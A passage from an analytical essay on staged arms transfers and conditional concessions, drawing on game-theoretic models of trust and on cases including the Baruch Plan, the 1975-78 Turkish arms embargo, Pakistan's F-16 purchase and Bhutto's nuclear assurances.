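Schelling also describes a weakness of small stages. If the only punishment is a large one, a party can break the rules a little at a time, so that no single violation seems serious enough to trigger it. A recipient might complete nine-tenths of every withdrawal and dare the supplier to cancel a whole squadron over a few missing kilometres. Schelling's remedy is to divide the punishment too. He suggests that a foreign aid donor should answer each small misuse of funds with a small cut, because the recipient will not believe a threat to end the whole programme.

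### When a first concession invites exploitation

In the example, the supplier knew how much the recipient gave up at each step. In reality it has to guess, and opponents of a first concession usually assume that an adversary will take it, give nothing in return, and ask for another. Several models of cooperation include such an adversary and specify when a first concession is a mistake.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, distinguishes trustworthy states, which prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, from untrustworthy states, which prefer to take advantage. Neither side knows the other's type, so a state must make a sacrifice to reassure its opponent. Kydd finds that this works between trustworthy states if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

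That condition is hard to meet because a state planning to exploit its opponent can want the opponent's trust even more than a peaceful state does. Suppose trust is worth 8 to a peaceful state and 12 to an aggressor planning a surprise attack. The aggressor will then make any sacrifice that the peaceful state would make, so the opponent learns nothing from a conciliatory gesture. The gesture becomes informative if it also removes the means of attack. If a state removes its forward tank divisions and bridging units, trust might be worth only 3 to an aggressor, and only a peaceful state would sacrifice 5 to gain it. Mikhail Gorbachev took a step of this type in December 1988, when he announced that he would withdraw tank divisions and river-crossing troops from Eastern Europe.

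Kydd's result conflicts with Osgood's advice to take steps small enough to be safe. An untrustworthy state can take such steps too, so a suspicious opponent has good reason to ignore them. Persistence helps only if the steps grow until they require a real sacrifice. On Kydd's account, a side invites exploitation if it relies on a gesture that required little sacrifice from its opponent.

The economist Joel Watson has studied how fast the stakes should grow. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) presents a recent model. In each period, one player, who can stand for the supplier, chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1. The other, who can stand for the recipient, then cooperates or betrays. If the recipient cooperates, both earn an amount proportional to the level and the game continues. If it betrays, it gains *x* times the level, the supplier loses an amount also proportional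 to the level, and the relationship ends. Only the recipient knows *x*.

Suppose that each period of full trust is worth 1 to each side, and that both value a benefit next period at 90 per cent of the same benefit now. Permanent cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A recipient whose *x* is 10 or less can cooperate permanently. One with a higher *x* will eventually betray the supplier, who would prefer this to happen while little is at stake.

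A recipient with an *x* of 15 and a present level of *a* gains 15*a* by betraying now. If it waits one period and then betrays at a new level *b*, it gains *a* + 13.5*b*. It therefore betrays now only if *b* is less than about 3.7 per cent higher than *a*. If the supplier plans to raise the level faster than that, the recipient does better to comply now and betray later. The percentage depends on the invented numbers, but a schedule in which each delivery is twice the size of the last gives a dishonest recipient a strong reason to wait.

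Hua and Watson find that a supplier that starts low enough and increases gradually can reach full cooperation with a reliable recipient, however likely it initially thought betrayal was. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 1999) finds that the result still holds when both partners are uncertain about each other. In the most efficient arrangements, unreliable partners reveal themselves quickly. The outcome is different in Watson's companion article, *Starting small and renegotiation*, which requires the plan to hold even when the partners have chances to revise it. That is closer to the position of governments, which rarely keep a schedule unchanged for long.

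Watson's models assume that a betrayal is visible at once and that the relationship has no fixed end. A supplier that learns of a breach two stages late has risked three instalments, and if both sides know which stage is last, the unravelling described above returns. Bidgood reports a related criticism of GRIT by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who argues that the method does not ensure that a state that reciprocated when the stakes were low will do so when they are high, and that its temptation to cheat grows with each round.

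Strict conditions also have a drawback. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which close reciprocity trades long-term trust for short-term cooperation. A recipient that loses the next delivery for every lapse will behave well whatever its intentions, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once deliveries end. A supplier will therefore struggle to use the same stage both to get reliable compliance and to learn about the recipient's intentions.

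Even a costly step may fail to convince the people who most need convincing. *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The respondents most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals polarized opinion further. If officials react like the public, a first concession will reassure the doves in the rival's government but leave the hawks unconvinced.

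Osgood replied to the charge of recklessness that doing nothing is also risky, and that in GRIT "the risk comes in small packages". That is a fair answer if each step carries only a small risk and the state can stop taking them.

### What laboratory games can tell us

Most tests of GRIT have taken place in psychology laboratories. In an early one in 1968, Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick had students play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Their version simulated an arms race in which players could keep missiles or convert them into factories, and in some games players could announce their moves beforehand. Some students unknowingly faced a programmed opponent that made small conciliatory moves, and they cooperated more than pairs of students who played each other.

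Svenn Lindskold and Michael Collins then compared GRIT with other strategies in an experiment published in 1978. Individuals and groups faced a programmed opponent that followed one of four strategies: GRIT, tit-for-tat (which copies the other player's last move), a competitive strategy, or cooperation half the time. GRIT produced the most cooperation from both individuals and groups. The comparison with tit-for-tat matters most because a player using tit-for-tat also rewards cooperation and punishes cheating, but never explains its moves or takes a fresh initiative after a setback. In a review published the same year, Lindskold concluded that laboratory research supported the main elements of GRIT, particularly announcing a conciliatory intention and then acting on it.

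Later experiments examined the models of trust. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. Hua and Watson describe three studies of starting small. In a prisoner's dilemma played twice, subjects who could choose the stakes started small to achieve cooperation. In a group game in which everyone's reward depended on the least cooperative member, cooperation was associated with stakes that rose gradually. In a partnership game with no fixed end, when subjects who knew little about each other had the option of starting at a low level, they used it and built trust.

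These results show that the mechanisms work on people, but student games differ from disputes between states in several ways. The experimenter reports every move truthfully, so players don't face the problem of a rival hiding missiles. They can lose only points or a few dollars, while states can lose territory. A programmed opponent doesn't change its strategy because of an election, an angry ally or a coup. Each pair of players also starts without a shared history, unlike India and Pakistan, which brought memories of 1947 and 1965 to every negotiation. In most of the games, cheating doesn't make a player stronger in the next round, but a state that cheats by keeping the aircraft it received does become stronger. The experiments are therefore better evidence for choosing between two conciliatory strategies than for deciding whether to conciliate at all.

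### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its atomic bombs in stages, but it failed to agree with the Soviet Union on who should go first. No other country had atomic bombs then, and the United States had only about nine. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous parts of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its remaining knowledge of how to make them.

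Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention prohibiting atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect, and controls would come afterwards. Each government was asking the other to give something up before getting anything in return. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to surveys and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

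Neither order protected the side that moved first. If the American plan had broken down halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet uranium was. Even if the plan had been completed, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace raised this objection in a July 1946 letter to Truman, complaining that other countries had to make binding commitments and disclose their resources at once, while the United States would release its knowledge only when it was satisfied with the controls. The plan also left the timing of the stages for later negotiation, so Moscow could not tell when the United States would have to take its steps.

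The United States took no first step of the kind Osgood described. It continued to make bombs, and on 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, it exploded one at Bikini Atoll. A pause in production or testing would have been small, visible and reversible. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none for a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

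Critics of Baruch believe that he designed a plan the Soviet Union was bound to reject, but a better sequence might also have failed. The historian David Holloway, who studied the Soviet project, thinks that Stalin was determined to have the bomb and that a different American policy would probably not have changed his mind. If Holloway is right, no way of dividing the American concession into steps could have succeeded, because Stalin valued what he had to give up more than anything on offer.

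### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In 1991 the same two countries instead made large cuts without agreeing on anything first. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. It would also take tactical weapons off its ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but did not make the American cuts depend on it. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, repeated the pledges and added to them. Among other things, Russia would eliminate a third of its naval tactical warheads and half of those for anti-aircraft missiles.

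The two sides made these cuts without a treaty or inspections, and much faster than negotiated cuts are usually made. The first strategic arms reduction treaty, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years. By the middle of 1992 the United States had brought home its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons, and it later dismantled the nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. Tactical warheads from the other former Soviet republics were back in Russia by May 1992.

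Bush's announcement followed most of Osgood's rules. It was public, invited the Soviets to reciprocate, and left the strategic deterrent intact. Osgood advised against a large first step, but Bush took one and the Soviets still responded within eight days. The most likely reason is that both governments already wanted the result. After the attempted coup in Moscow in August, they feared losing control of small, portable warheads scattered across a disintegrating country. American nuclear shells in Germany had also lost their purpose when Germany reunified and Soviet troops started to leave. A concession that gives up little is easy to offer and match, but by Kydd's reasoning the other side learns little from it about one's intentions in harder cases.

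Nobody has verified how many warheads Russia destroyed. Russia has reported carrying out nearly all its pledges. American officials have said since 2004 that it did not fully keep its pledges on ground-force warheads, and Russia has replied that the initiatives were political declarations, not legal obligations. Critics conclude that such cuts are quick to make but easy to reverse, and that each side can interpret its own promise. Defenders answer, probably correctly, that a treaty would have come too late to get the weapons out of the republics. They have a weaker answer on counting, because neither government declared how many tactical warheads it had in 1991, and outside estimates of the Soviet stock differed by many thousands. Even if Russia opened every depot today, inspectors could count the remaining warheads, but without an agreed starting figure they could not work out how many had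 been destroyed.

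## Separating sales, credit and grants

After dividing a release into stages and settling who moves first, a supplier has to decide who pays for each stage. A rival faces the same threat whether an air force gets an aircraft as a grant, on credit or for cash, but the form of payment changes what the supplier spends, whose approval it needs, how other governments interpret the transfer, and how easily the supplier can stop it.

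### What each form involves

The main differences, in American practice, are these:

| Form | Cost to the supplier | Approval | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The full price | Congress must vote the money | Supply ends when Congress votes no more money |
| Credit | Little if the recipient repays, up to the whole loan if it defaults | Congress must permit the lending and set money aside against default | The supplier can refuse new loans, but the recipient still owes for the old ones |
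| Government sale for cash | Very little, since the buyer pays the price and an administrative fee | The administration decides, and Congress can object to large sales | The supplier can cancel, but may be left holding goods the buyer has paid for |
| Commercial sale | Only the cost of licensing and checks | The State Department issues a licence, and Congress can object to large sales | The State Department can revoke the licence, at the manufacturer's expense |

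To block a sale today, both houses of Congress must pass a resolution that the President can veto, so opponents usually need two-thirds of each house. Grants need money from Congress, so opponents only have to keep that money out of a bill, which one determined committee chairman may be able to do. A sale can therefore go ahead under a Congress that would never fund a grant, which is one reason sales tend to resume before grants.

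A supplier may also prefer this order for policy reasons. Under a grant, the supplier's taxpayers pay for the recipient's army, which other governments take as a sign of alignment. A cash sale implies only that the supplier is willing to let the recipient have the weapon. The recipient's budget then limits how much it buys, and the supplier may make money, as the US government does from its charge on sales of AI chips to China. A supplier that wants to end a punishment without appearing to approve of the recipient's conduct can therefore reopen sales and withhold grants.

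The recipient judges the offer by what it had before. If it always paid cash, reopening sales restores its old position. If it relied on grants, it must now pay full price and may see the change as a continuing penalty, as Pakistan had reason to do when its grants ended in 1967. Credit makes buying easier but leaves a debt. A country short of dollars may be unable to buy even when it is allowed to. Still, a poor recipient does not always prefer grants, and in 1975 Turkey refused one because it was not allowed to buy.

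### The cut-off of February 1975

When Congress stopped the supply, Turkey was receiving American arms in all of these forms. The State Department's February 1975 intelligence memorandum, *Turkey After the US Arms Cutoff*, estimated that the United States had supplied over 90 per cent of Turkey's military equipment, including more than $3 billion in grant aid since 1950. Nearly 30 per cent of the undelivered grant aid was for spare parts and repairs. Turkey had also bought 40 F-4E fighter-bombers through the government-sales programme, eventually with the help of American credit, and had received 16 of them.

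The House of Representatives began voting in September 1974 to end military aid to Turkey, which had used American weapons to invade Cyprus. President Ford vetoed two versions in October. In December the House voted 297 to 98 to cut off military aid at once unless the President certified that Turkey was complying with American arms law and that there had been substantial progress towards a military settlement on the island. The embargo took effect at midnight on 5 February 1975.

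A memorandum in *Turkey*, a file of White House papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, describes how officials halted military shipments to the country. Depots and manufacturers held goods awaiting shipment, and the State Department suspended licences for commercial cargo that had not yet left American ports. Two ships already at sea with grant cargo, the Export Buyer and the Elizabeth Lykes, were to bring it back. But Washington could not recall the Firat, a Turkish ship that had sailed on 3 February with vehicles, ammunition and weapons, some of them grants and some purchases. Its ability to stop a cargo depended on who controlled the shipment rather than who had paid for the goods.

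The embargo also did not distinguish between gifts and purchases. Turkey could not collect what it had paid for, buy from private American firms, or obtain American-designed parts from other NATO countries. The intelligence memorandum forecast a serious effect on the Turkish air force in about three months and on the other services somewhat later. Senior Turkish officers reportedly believed that in a war with Greece their forces would run short of parts after seven to ten days.

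Turkey responded by spending more of its own money. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSSM 227*, a government study of August 1975, describes a $2.9 billion plan to modernise the Turkish forces. Turkey was to pay about 48 per cent, and foreign governments, mainly the United States, the rest. In June 1975 Turkey raised its own share by about half and shortened the plan from ten years to six. It also looked abroad for help, and Libya had apparently paid for F-104 fighters from Italy, at almost $4 million each. But money could not replace American parts, and the intelligence analysts saw no combination of other suppliers that could soon keep the Turkish forces at their existing strength.

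### The bases and the refused gift

Turkey could also withhold access to the military installations the United States used there, which numbered about two dozen and included some that monitored Soviet missile tests. On 17 June 1975 the Turkish government declared the agreement covering them invalid and asked for negotiations within 30 days. On 24 July the House rejected a bill that would have lifted part of the embargo. The next day the Turkish cabinet suspended activities at the joint installations and put them under Turkish control, but exempted the air base at Incirlik for NATO tasks. The Washington Post reported at the time that Turkey had closed 26 bases, while Cebeci (2026), in *Middle Power Agency*, counts 21, with 5,000 military and civilian staff.

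Ford met Turkey's prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, in Helsinki on 31 July. According to a Washington Post report in another of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Turkey* files, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told reporters that Ford had offered $50 million in emergency military aid and that Demirel had declined. Kissinger said Turkey thought it contradictory to accept a gift when it could not buy arms or receive those it had already bought. Turkish officials said that nobody had mentioned a specific sum, and some observers suspected Kissinger of making Turkey sound more stubborn than it was to put pressure on Congress.

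The refusal made financial sense, because about $185 million worth of Turkish purchases was stuck in the United States. The offer relied on a special power that let the President give any country up to $50 million in aid a year, regardless of other laws. According to the White House papers, this power covered only grants. Ford could not use it to release Turkey's purchases, to let NATO allies pass on American-designed parts, or to return Turkish equipment sent to the United States for reconditioning. Because he would have been acting alone, Turkey would still have seen Congress as hostile. A grant also could not replace the right to buy, which was part of being an ally. Demirel said that relations with the United States were "not measured by money".

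American officials had similarly thought it most logical to begin the release with the goods under contract and with commercial sales, and then to add government sales and credit.

### The law of October 1975

Congress adopted that order. The Senate passed S. 2230 by 47 votes to 46 on the night of the Helsinki meeting, but the chairman of the House Rules Committee refused to let the House vote before the summer recess. The House approved it on 2 October by 237 to 176. According to The Press' *House lifts arms ban on Turkey* (1975), several members who had voted against the July bill said they changed sides because the embargo had failed to produce a settlement on Cyprus. The goods under contract included the 24 F-4s that Turkey had not received.

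The law treated each form of transfer differently. Turkey could receive the contracted goods and buy commercially as soon as the President certified that this was important to American security. For government sales and credit, it had to wait until Congress passed the year's foreign aid legislation, and then it could get only what the President certified it needed for its NATO duties. The President had to notify Congress of any government sale of $25 million or more, and the two houses could stop it within 20 days by a resolution he could not veto. His budget office objected that this was unconstitutional, though according to the White House file the same rule already applied to large arms sales generally. (The Supreme Court ruled against such resolutions in 1983, so Congress now needs one that the President can veto.) The law expressly gave no authority for grants.

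The law's conditions on the cease-fire, troop numbers and American weapons protected Greece and the Greek Cypriots against a further Turkish advance, but Turkey could meet them by leaving its army on Cyprus where it was.

Turkey still kept the intelligence installations closed, insisting that they would not reopen until both countries had approved a new defence agreement.

### The agreement of 1976

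The two governments signed the new agreement in March 1976. The American negotiators explained it to the Senate that September, in a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *United States-Turkish Defense Cooperation Agreement* (1977). The United States would provide $1 billion over four years, made up of $200 million in grants and $800 million in guaranteed loans. Congress had to set aside only 10 per cent of the value of the loans, so the package required $280 million in appropriations.

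This restored military grants to Turkey, which would now get just over half the $374.2 million it had received in the four years before the embargo. Most of the new money would be loans. Robert Ellsworth, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the senators that the loans should involve no net expense to the United States. That was true only if Turkey repaid them, and by 1978 it was rescheduling its foreign debts.

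Senator Claiborne Pell objected that the United States would be paying an ally rent for bases that helped to defend that ally. Ellsworth denied that the payments were rent and said that Turkey needed outside help to maintain its forces. But Turkey would receive the payments only while the agreement on the bases lasted, because the agreement provided that American defence support would stop on the day either country ended it.

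The agreement did not mention Cyprus. The State Department told the committee that Turkey had refused any reference to it for domestic political reasons, and that insisting on one would have made an agreement impossible. Pell thought that approving the agreement would remove any incentive for Turkey to compromise. He said Congress had already eased the embargo in October 1975 and authorised more aid in June 1976, and had got no progress on Cyprus in return. Congress never approved the agreement, so it did not take effect.

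### Repeal and the Greek assurances

When Jimmy Carter ran for President in 1976, he criticised Ford's policy as too favourable to Turkey and promised high-level diplomacy on Cyprus. By early 1978 the diplomacy had stalled, but he asked Congress to end the embargo anyway. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on the period, many officials believed the embargo was damaging Turkey's defences and therefore NATO's. Supporters of the embargo accused Carter of breaking his promise.

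The Greek prime minister, Constantine Karamanlis, wrote to Carter shortly before the final vote in the House. Karamanlis, in *Letter From Greek Prime Minister Karamanlis to President Carter*, argued that ending the embargo would make Turkey more intransigent, both on Cyprus and in its dispute with Greece over the Aegean Sea. If Congress ended it all the same, he wanted three assurances:

1. A just settlement on Cyprus would remain a main American concern, and the President and Congress would keep progress under review and decide aid to Turkey accordingly.
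2. Military aid to both countries would be only for defence and would preserve the existing balance of strength between them.
3. The United States would support peaceful settlement of the Aegean disputes and strongly oppose any attempt to settle them by force.

Karamanlis pointed out that American officials had already given Greece these assurances in letters, testimony and conversation. He now wanted them from Congress, which controlled the money. The Senate passed Senator Robert Byrd's amendment by 57 to 42 on 25 July 1978, according to the Byrd Center's *Turkish Arms Embargo Part II*. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the assurances were already in the amendment, which also called for another $35 million in aid to Greece. The House version contained the assurances only in part, and Christopher told Carter on 1 August, the day of the House vote, that it was probably too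 late to add the rest. After the House voted for repeal, Carter came close to giving the third assurance in *Arms Embargo Against Turkey*, which promised that the United States would "actively and unequivocally" oppose any attempt to impose a military solution.

The second was the hardest to keep. The United States could match aid to Turkey with aid to Greece, but neither government could be sure that equal sums would buy equal military strength, particularly when much of the Turkish money would go toward repairing neglected equipment.

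The new law required the President to certify Turkey's conduct before full military cooperation could resume. In September, Carter (1978) certified in *Memorandum From the President on United States-Turkey Military Cooperation* that resumption was in the interest of the United States and NATO. He also certified that Turkey was acting in good faith to achieve a just settlement, the early return of refugees, the continued removal of Turkish troops "in the context of a solution", and early talks between the two communities. A President can easily sign a certificate of good faith, which is almost impossible for anyone else to disprove. Carter did not have to show that a given number of refugees had gone home or troops had left, and Turkish troops are still on the island.

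### Did the embargo gain or lose leverage?

The Ford administration argued that the embargo had made Turkey less willing to compromise. It noted in briefing papers that in January and early February 1975 the Turkish side had offered to reopen Nicosia airport, share the harbour at Famagusta and let several thousand refugees return. The Greek Cypriots rejected the proposals and broke off the talks on 13 February. The papers do not mention that Turkish Cypriot leaders proclaimed a separate federated state the same day, which gave the Greek Cypriots a strong reason to leave. The administration also said that the United States could mediate only if both Greece and Turkey trusted it.

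The embargo's supporters in Congress, including Senator Thomas Eagleton and Representatives Paul Sarbanes, Benjamin Rosenthal and John Brademas, thought it would push Turkey towards a reasonable settlement, and that more arms would encourage Turkey to stay on Cyprus. After Turkey closed the bases, they added that lifting the embargo would mean giving in to pressure. Other opponents of repeal feared that countries with American arms would conclude they could ignore the limits on using them. The administration replied that six months without supplies was warning enough. Opponents also accused the administration of weakening the embargo, which it denied.

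Turkey's government said it could not be accommodating on Cyprus while the embargo threatened its own security. Demirel wrote in *Letter From Turkish Prime Minister Demirel to President Carter* that the embargo had caused serious difficulties at home. The American study of August 1975 found that Turkey had invested so much in men, material and prestige that changing course would be very hard, and that Turkish politics had produced no leader strong enough to make concessions. The State Department's historian finds that Greece was concerned more about military competition in the Aegean than about Cyprus. Greece therefore also wanted the embargo because it kept Turkish aircraft on the ground, which was useful even if no Turkish troops left Cyprus.

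The evidence supports the administration's view that the embargo failed to produce a settlement, but it does not show that relaxing the embargo worked better. Turkey made no decisive concession after the embargo began, after Congress eased it in 1975, or after Congress ended it in 1978. A recipient will make concessions for a release only if it expects to get less by waiting, and Turkey had good reason to wait because the US President opposed the embargo from the start and lobbied openly against it. In February 1975, Turkish leaders still hoped that supplies would soon resume.

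The embargo's terms were also poorly suited to bargaining, because "substantial progress" on Cyprus depended partly on the Greek Cypriots and Turkey could not be sure of regaining its supplies by its own actions. According to the intelligence memorandum of February 1975, there was no chance that Turkey would soon soften its general position, but it would have more reason to withdraw some units if it ran short of parts and believed that a withdrawal would bring back American deliveries. Congress could have offered a more practical exchange, with a stated number of aircraft for the withdrawal of a stated number of troops. It never did, so the embargo is weak evidence about whether such an offer would have succeeded.

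Turkey's own leverage is easier to see, though its size is disputed. Cebeci argues that Turkey used the base closures to extract the 1975 law, the 1976 agreement and the repeal. The timing supports him on the 1975 law, since the House reversed itself ten weeks after the closures. But the 1976 agreement never took effect, and Turkey waited three years for the repeal. American experts also disagreed about how useful the bases were. Herbert Scoville, a former senior CIA official, told a congressman that they were of marginal use for verifying arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. Fred Iklé, who headed the government's arms control agency, answered that future agreements would need more monitoring, and that without the bases nobody could observe certain likely cruise missile tests. Iklé was working for an administration that wanted the embargo lifted, but a supplier deciding how hard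 to press would have needed to know how much the bases mattered for verification before Turkey closed them.

### Pakistan's F-16s in 2016

Congress stopped arms sales and grants to Turkey at the same time, then allowed sales to resume. Forty years later, it did not block a sale to Pakistan and objected only to paying for part of it.

In February 2016 the Obama administration notified Congress that it intended to sell Pakistan up to eight F-16 fighters, with radar and other equipment, for about $699 million. India summoned the American ambassador to protest. Senator Rand Paul tried to block the sale, but in March the Senate voted 71 to 24 to set his resolution aside.

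The administration had planned to cover about $430 million of the price with U.S. foreign military financing, leaving Pakistan to pay about $270 million. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused to let the aid pay for the aircraft because he said Pakistan was still sheltering the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group that attacked American troops. He could block the money without a Senate majority because the administration would not spend it over his objection.

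In early May the State Department said publicly that Pakistan would have to use its own money. The price to Pakistan for the same eight aircraft had risen from about $270 million to about $700 million. Pakistan's government insisted on the original terms and said it would look elsewhere otherwise. Pakistan did not sign the offer before it lapsed at the end of May, and did not get the aircraft.

Senators who voted with the majority could say that they had not denied Pakistan anything, since it remained free to buy the aircraft. Pakistan saw the loss of the subsidy as the withdrawal of an offer. It could have paid cash, as it largely had for 18 new F-16s in the previous decade, but it apparently decided that eight more were not worth the full price. Corker's refusal saved the United States $430 million on the aircraft, but Pakistan did not give up the Haqqani network to get the discount back.

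## Public conditions and private assurances

A supplier has to decide which terms of a release to publish. Governments often put some conditions in a law or a joint statement and promise the rest in confidence, because private promises let them agree to things they could not defend in public. In 1978, however, Greek Prime Minister Konstantinos Karamanlis wanted his assurances on record from the U.S. Congress.

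### Why governments keep promises private

In political science, an audience cost is the support a leader loses at home by backing down from a public commitment. James Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs make public threats believable because they make leaders less likely to back down. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans thought less of a president who made a threat and failed to carry it out than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied past crises and countered in 2011 that leaders rarely make threats so clear that they can't back down, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency.

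The political cost of yielding in public can prevent a useful concession. Shuhei Kurizaki showed in a 2007 model that a private threat can work as well as a public one, because the leader who receives it can give way without humiliation. For example, a leader who would gain 5 from a bargain but lose 8 at home if voters saw him yield will refuse a public deal. If he can concede in secret, with a one-in-four chance of a leak, his expected loss is 2, so he accepts.

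Secrecy also gives the leader less reason to keep the promise. Suppose he could later gain 3 by breaking his word and would lose 6 if the public saw him do it. He would keep a public promise, but if breaking a private one carried only a one-in-four chance of exposure, his expected loss would fall to 1.5 and he would break it. The other government may therefore have to choose between a weak private promise and none at all.

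In the Cuban missile crisis, a private promise helped settle a public confrontation. On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, but that the United States could not make this part of a public agreement. Keeping the promise private let President Kennedy avoid appearing to sell out an ally under threat. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. He had no signed text to enforce, but the promise had a deadline and concerned large objects at known sites, which made it easier to check. The last of the missiles left Turkey in April 1963.

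A supplier may also use a private assurance to calm another government, usually the recipient's rival or a recipient that fears the supplier is about to abandon it. Private wording is easier to adjust because nobody has to explain the change to a parliament. But when each government keeps its own record of a conversation, the records can differ, and courts and legislatures cannot enforce a promise they have never seen. A new government may not know of its predecessor's promise, and will lose little by ignoring it.

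Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2013 that secret reassurance can be believable because the adversary could leak it. By taking that risk, a leader shows that the offer is serious. This works only if the adversary can prove what the leader said.

### Bhutto's assurances in 1975

When Bhutto visited Washington in February 1975, the United States had all but decided to lift its embargo on sales of lethal arms to South Asia. Ford told him in the Oval Office on 5 February that only the timing remained to be settled, according to the White House memorandum of the meeting. Kissinger then raised nuclear weapons. India had exploded a nuclear device nine months earlier, and Representative Lee Hamilton had asked Kissinger what the United States would get for its arms. Kissinger wanted to be able to answer that it had obtained some nuclear restraint.

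Bhutto replied that Pakistan would have a nuclear programme, but that he was not "enchanted" by exploding something if Pakistan's security needs were met. "If our security is assured, we will be reasonable," he said. After he left, Kissinger told Ford that a nuclear statement by Bhutto would be "a lot of eyewash". He still thought a statement would be marginally useful, because without American arms Pakistan would "go all out". Ford had already promised the arms sales, so Bhutto had little reason to offer anything firmer.

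The two sides also left the size of the first sales to a private understanding. Pakistan's minister of state for defence, Aziz Ahmed, called a limit of $25 million "a slap in the face", and Kissinger answered that the figure was Pakistan's own. Kissinger intended to announce the principle of cash sales without giving a figure, and to stress that the early purchases were small and defensive. Bhutto agreed to start gradually as long as there was no limit in principle. India would therefore not learn the figure, which might have made the change in policy less alarming.

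The State Department's *The Secretary's Meetings with Prime Minister Bhutto* (1975) records that the talks continued that afternoon. Pakistan's foreign secretary, Agha Shahi, said the country's one power reactor was already under safeguards, the international inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Kissinger asked whether he could say that Pakistan would do no nuclear work outside safeguards, and offered to draft a statement for Bhutto to make later. Bhutto said Pakistan would sign the nuclear non-proliferation treaty if India did. Kissinger told him of the arms, "This is a commitment," but both governments would say publicly that the matter was still under consideration.

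Eleven days later an American diplomat described some of these talks to an Indian official, according to the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi's cable *Military Sales Policy* (1975). He said Washington had made no final decision. He also said Bhutto had privately declared that Pakistan had turned away from confrontation with India and was committed to the Simla process, the negotiations that followed the two countries' 1972 peace agreement. India was about to reach a settlement with the Kashmiri leader Sheikh Abdullah, and Bhutto had promised to keep Pakistan's reaction under control. The legible parts of the cable contain nothing about Bhutto's nuclear assurance.

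The Indian official said Bhutto had offered similar words at Simla, where he disowned his old slogan of "confrontation for one thousand years", but had changed his tone on returning home. Bhutto's public statements contradicted his helpful private ones. The official also feared that new arms would turn opinion in Pakistan against the Simla process even if nobody used them, and Bhutto's assurance about his own intentions could not answer that fear. A mild public speech in Pakistan would have reassured India more than a friendly remark in Washington, because Bhutto would have had to defend the speech to his own voters.

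Some of what Bhutto and Shahi said could be checked, since inspectors could visit the reactor and anyone could watch how Pakistan reacted to the Kashmir settlement. But nobody could check whether Bhutto was committed to Simla, or whether he was being "reasonable", which depended on his own view of Pakistan's security. Inspections of declared plants also could not rule out undeclared ones, and Pakistan later enriched uranium for its bombs at Kahuta, outside safeguards. Historians usually date its weapons programme to a meeting Bhutto held with scientists at Multan in January 1972.

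A year after the visit, the United States was describing Bhutto's promise in firmer terms. Pakistan was trying to buy a heavy-water plant from West Germany and a plant from France that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. In *Telegram 40475 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* (1976), Under Secretary Joseph Sisco reminded Pakistan's ambassador of Bhutto's "assurances" that Pakistan would not move towards a nuclear explosive device. Sisco did not mention that Bhutto, in the two conversations of 5 February, had made his restraint depend on Pakistan's security.

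He also could not accuse Pakistan of breaking its word, because it was buying the French plant under safeguards. He said only that the purchases might make others doubt Pakistan's assurances, and insisted that he did not doubt them himself. The ambassador answered that Pakistan lacked fossil fuels and would need nuclear power. He also offered a more precise promise. For twenty years, Pakistan would presume that any further plant of the same type used French technology and would accept safeguards on it. Pakistan would state this only in a closed session of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. Inspectors could have tested such a promise if they knew where to look.

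### The three texts of 1982

The arrangement over Taiwan involved different promises to different audiences on a larger scale. When the United States recognised the People's Republic of China in January 1979, the two governments left American arms sales to Taiwan unsettled. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, wanted an end date for the sales.

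The *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique* (American Institute in Taiwan, 1982) set out the two governments' compromise, published on 17 August 1982. China described "a fundamental policy of striving for peaceful reunification". The United States said it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales, and that its sales would not exceed the level of recent years "in qualitative or in quantitative terms". It intended to reduce them gradually, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution". The only link between the two policies was the phrase that introduced the American pledge, "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides".

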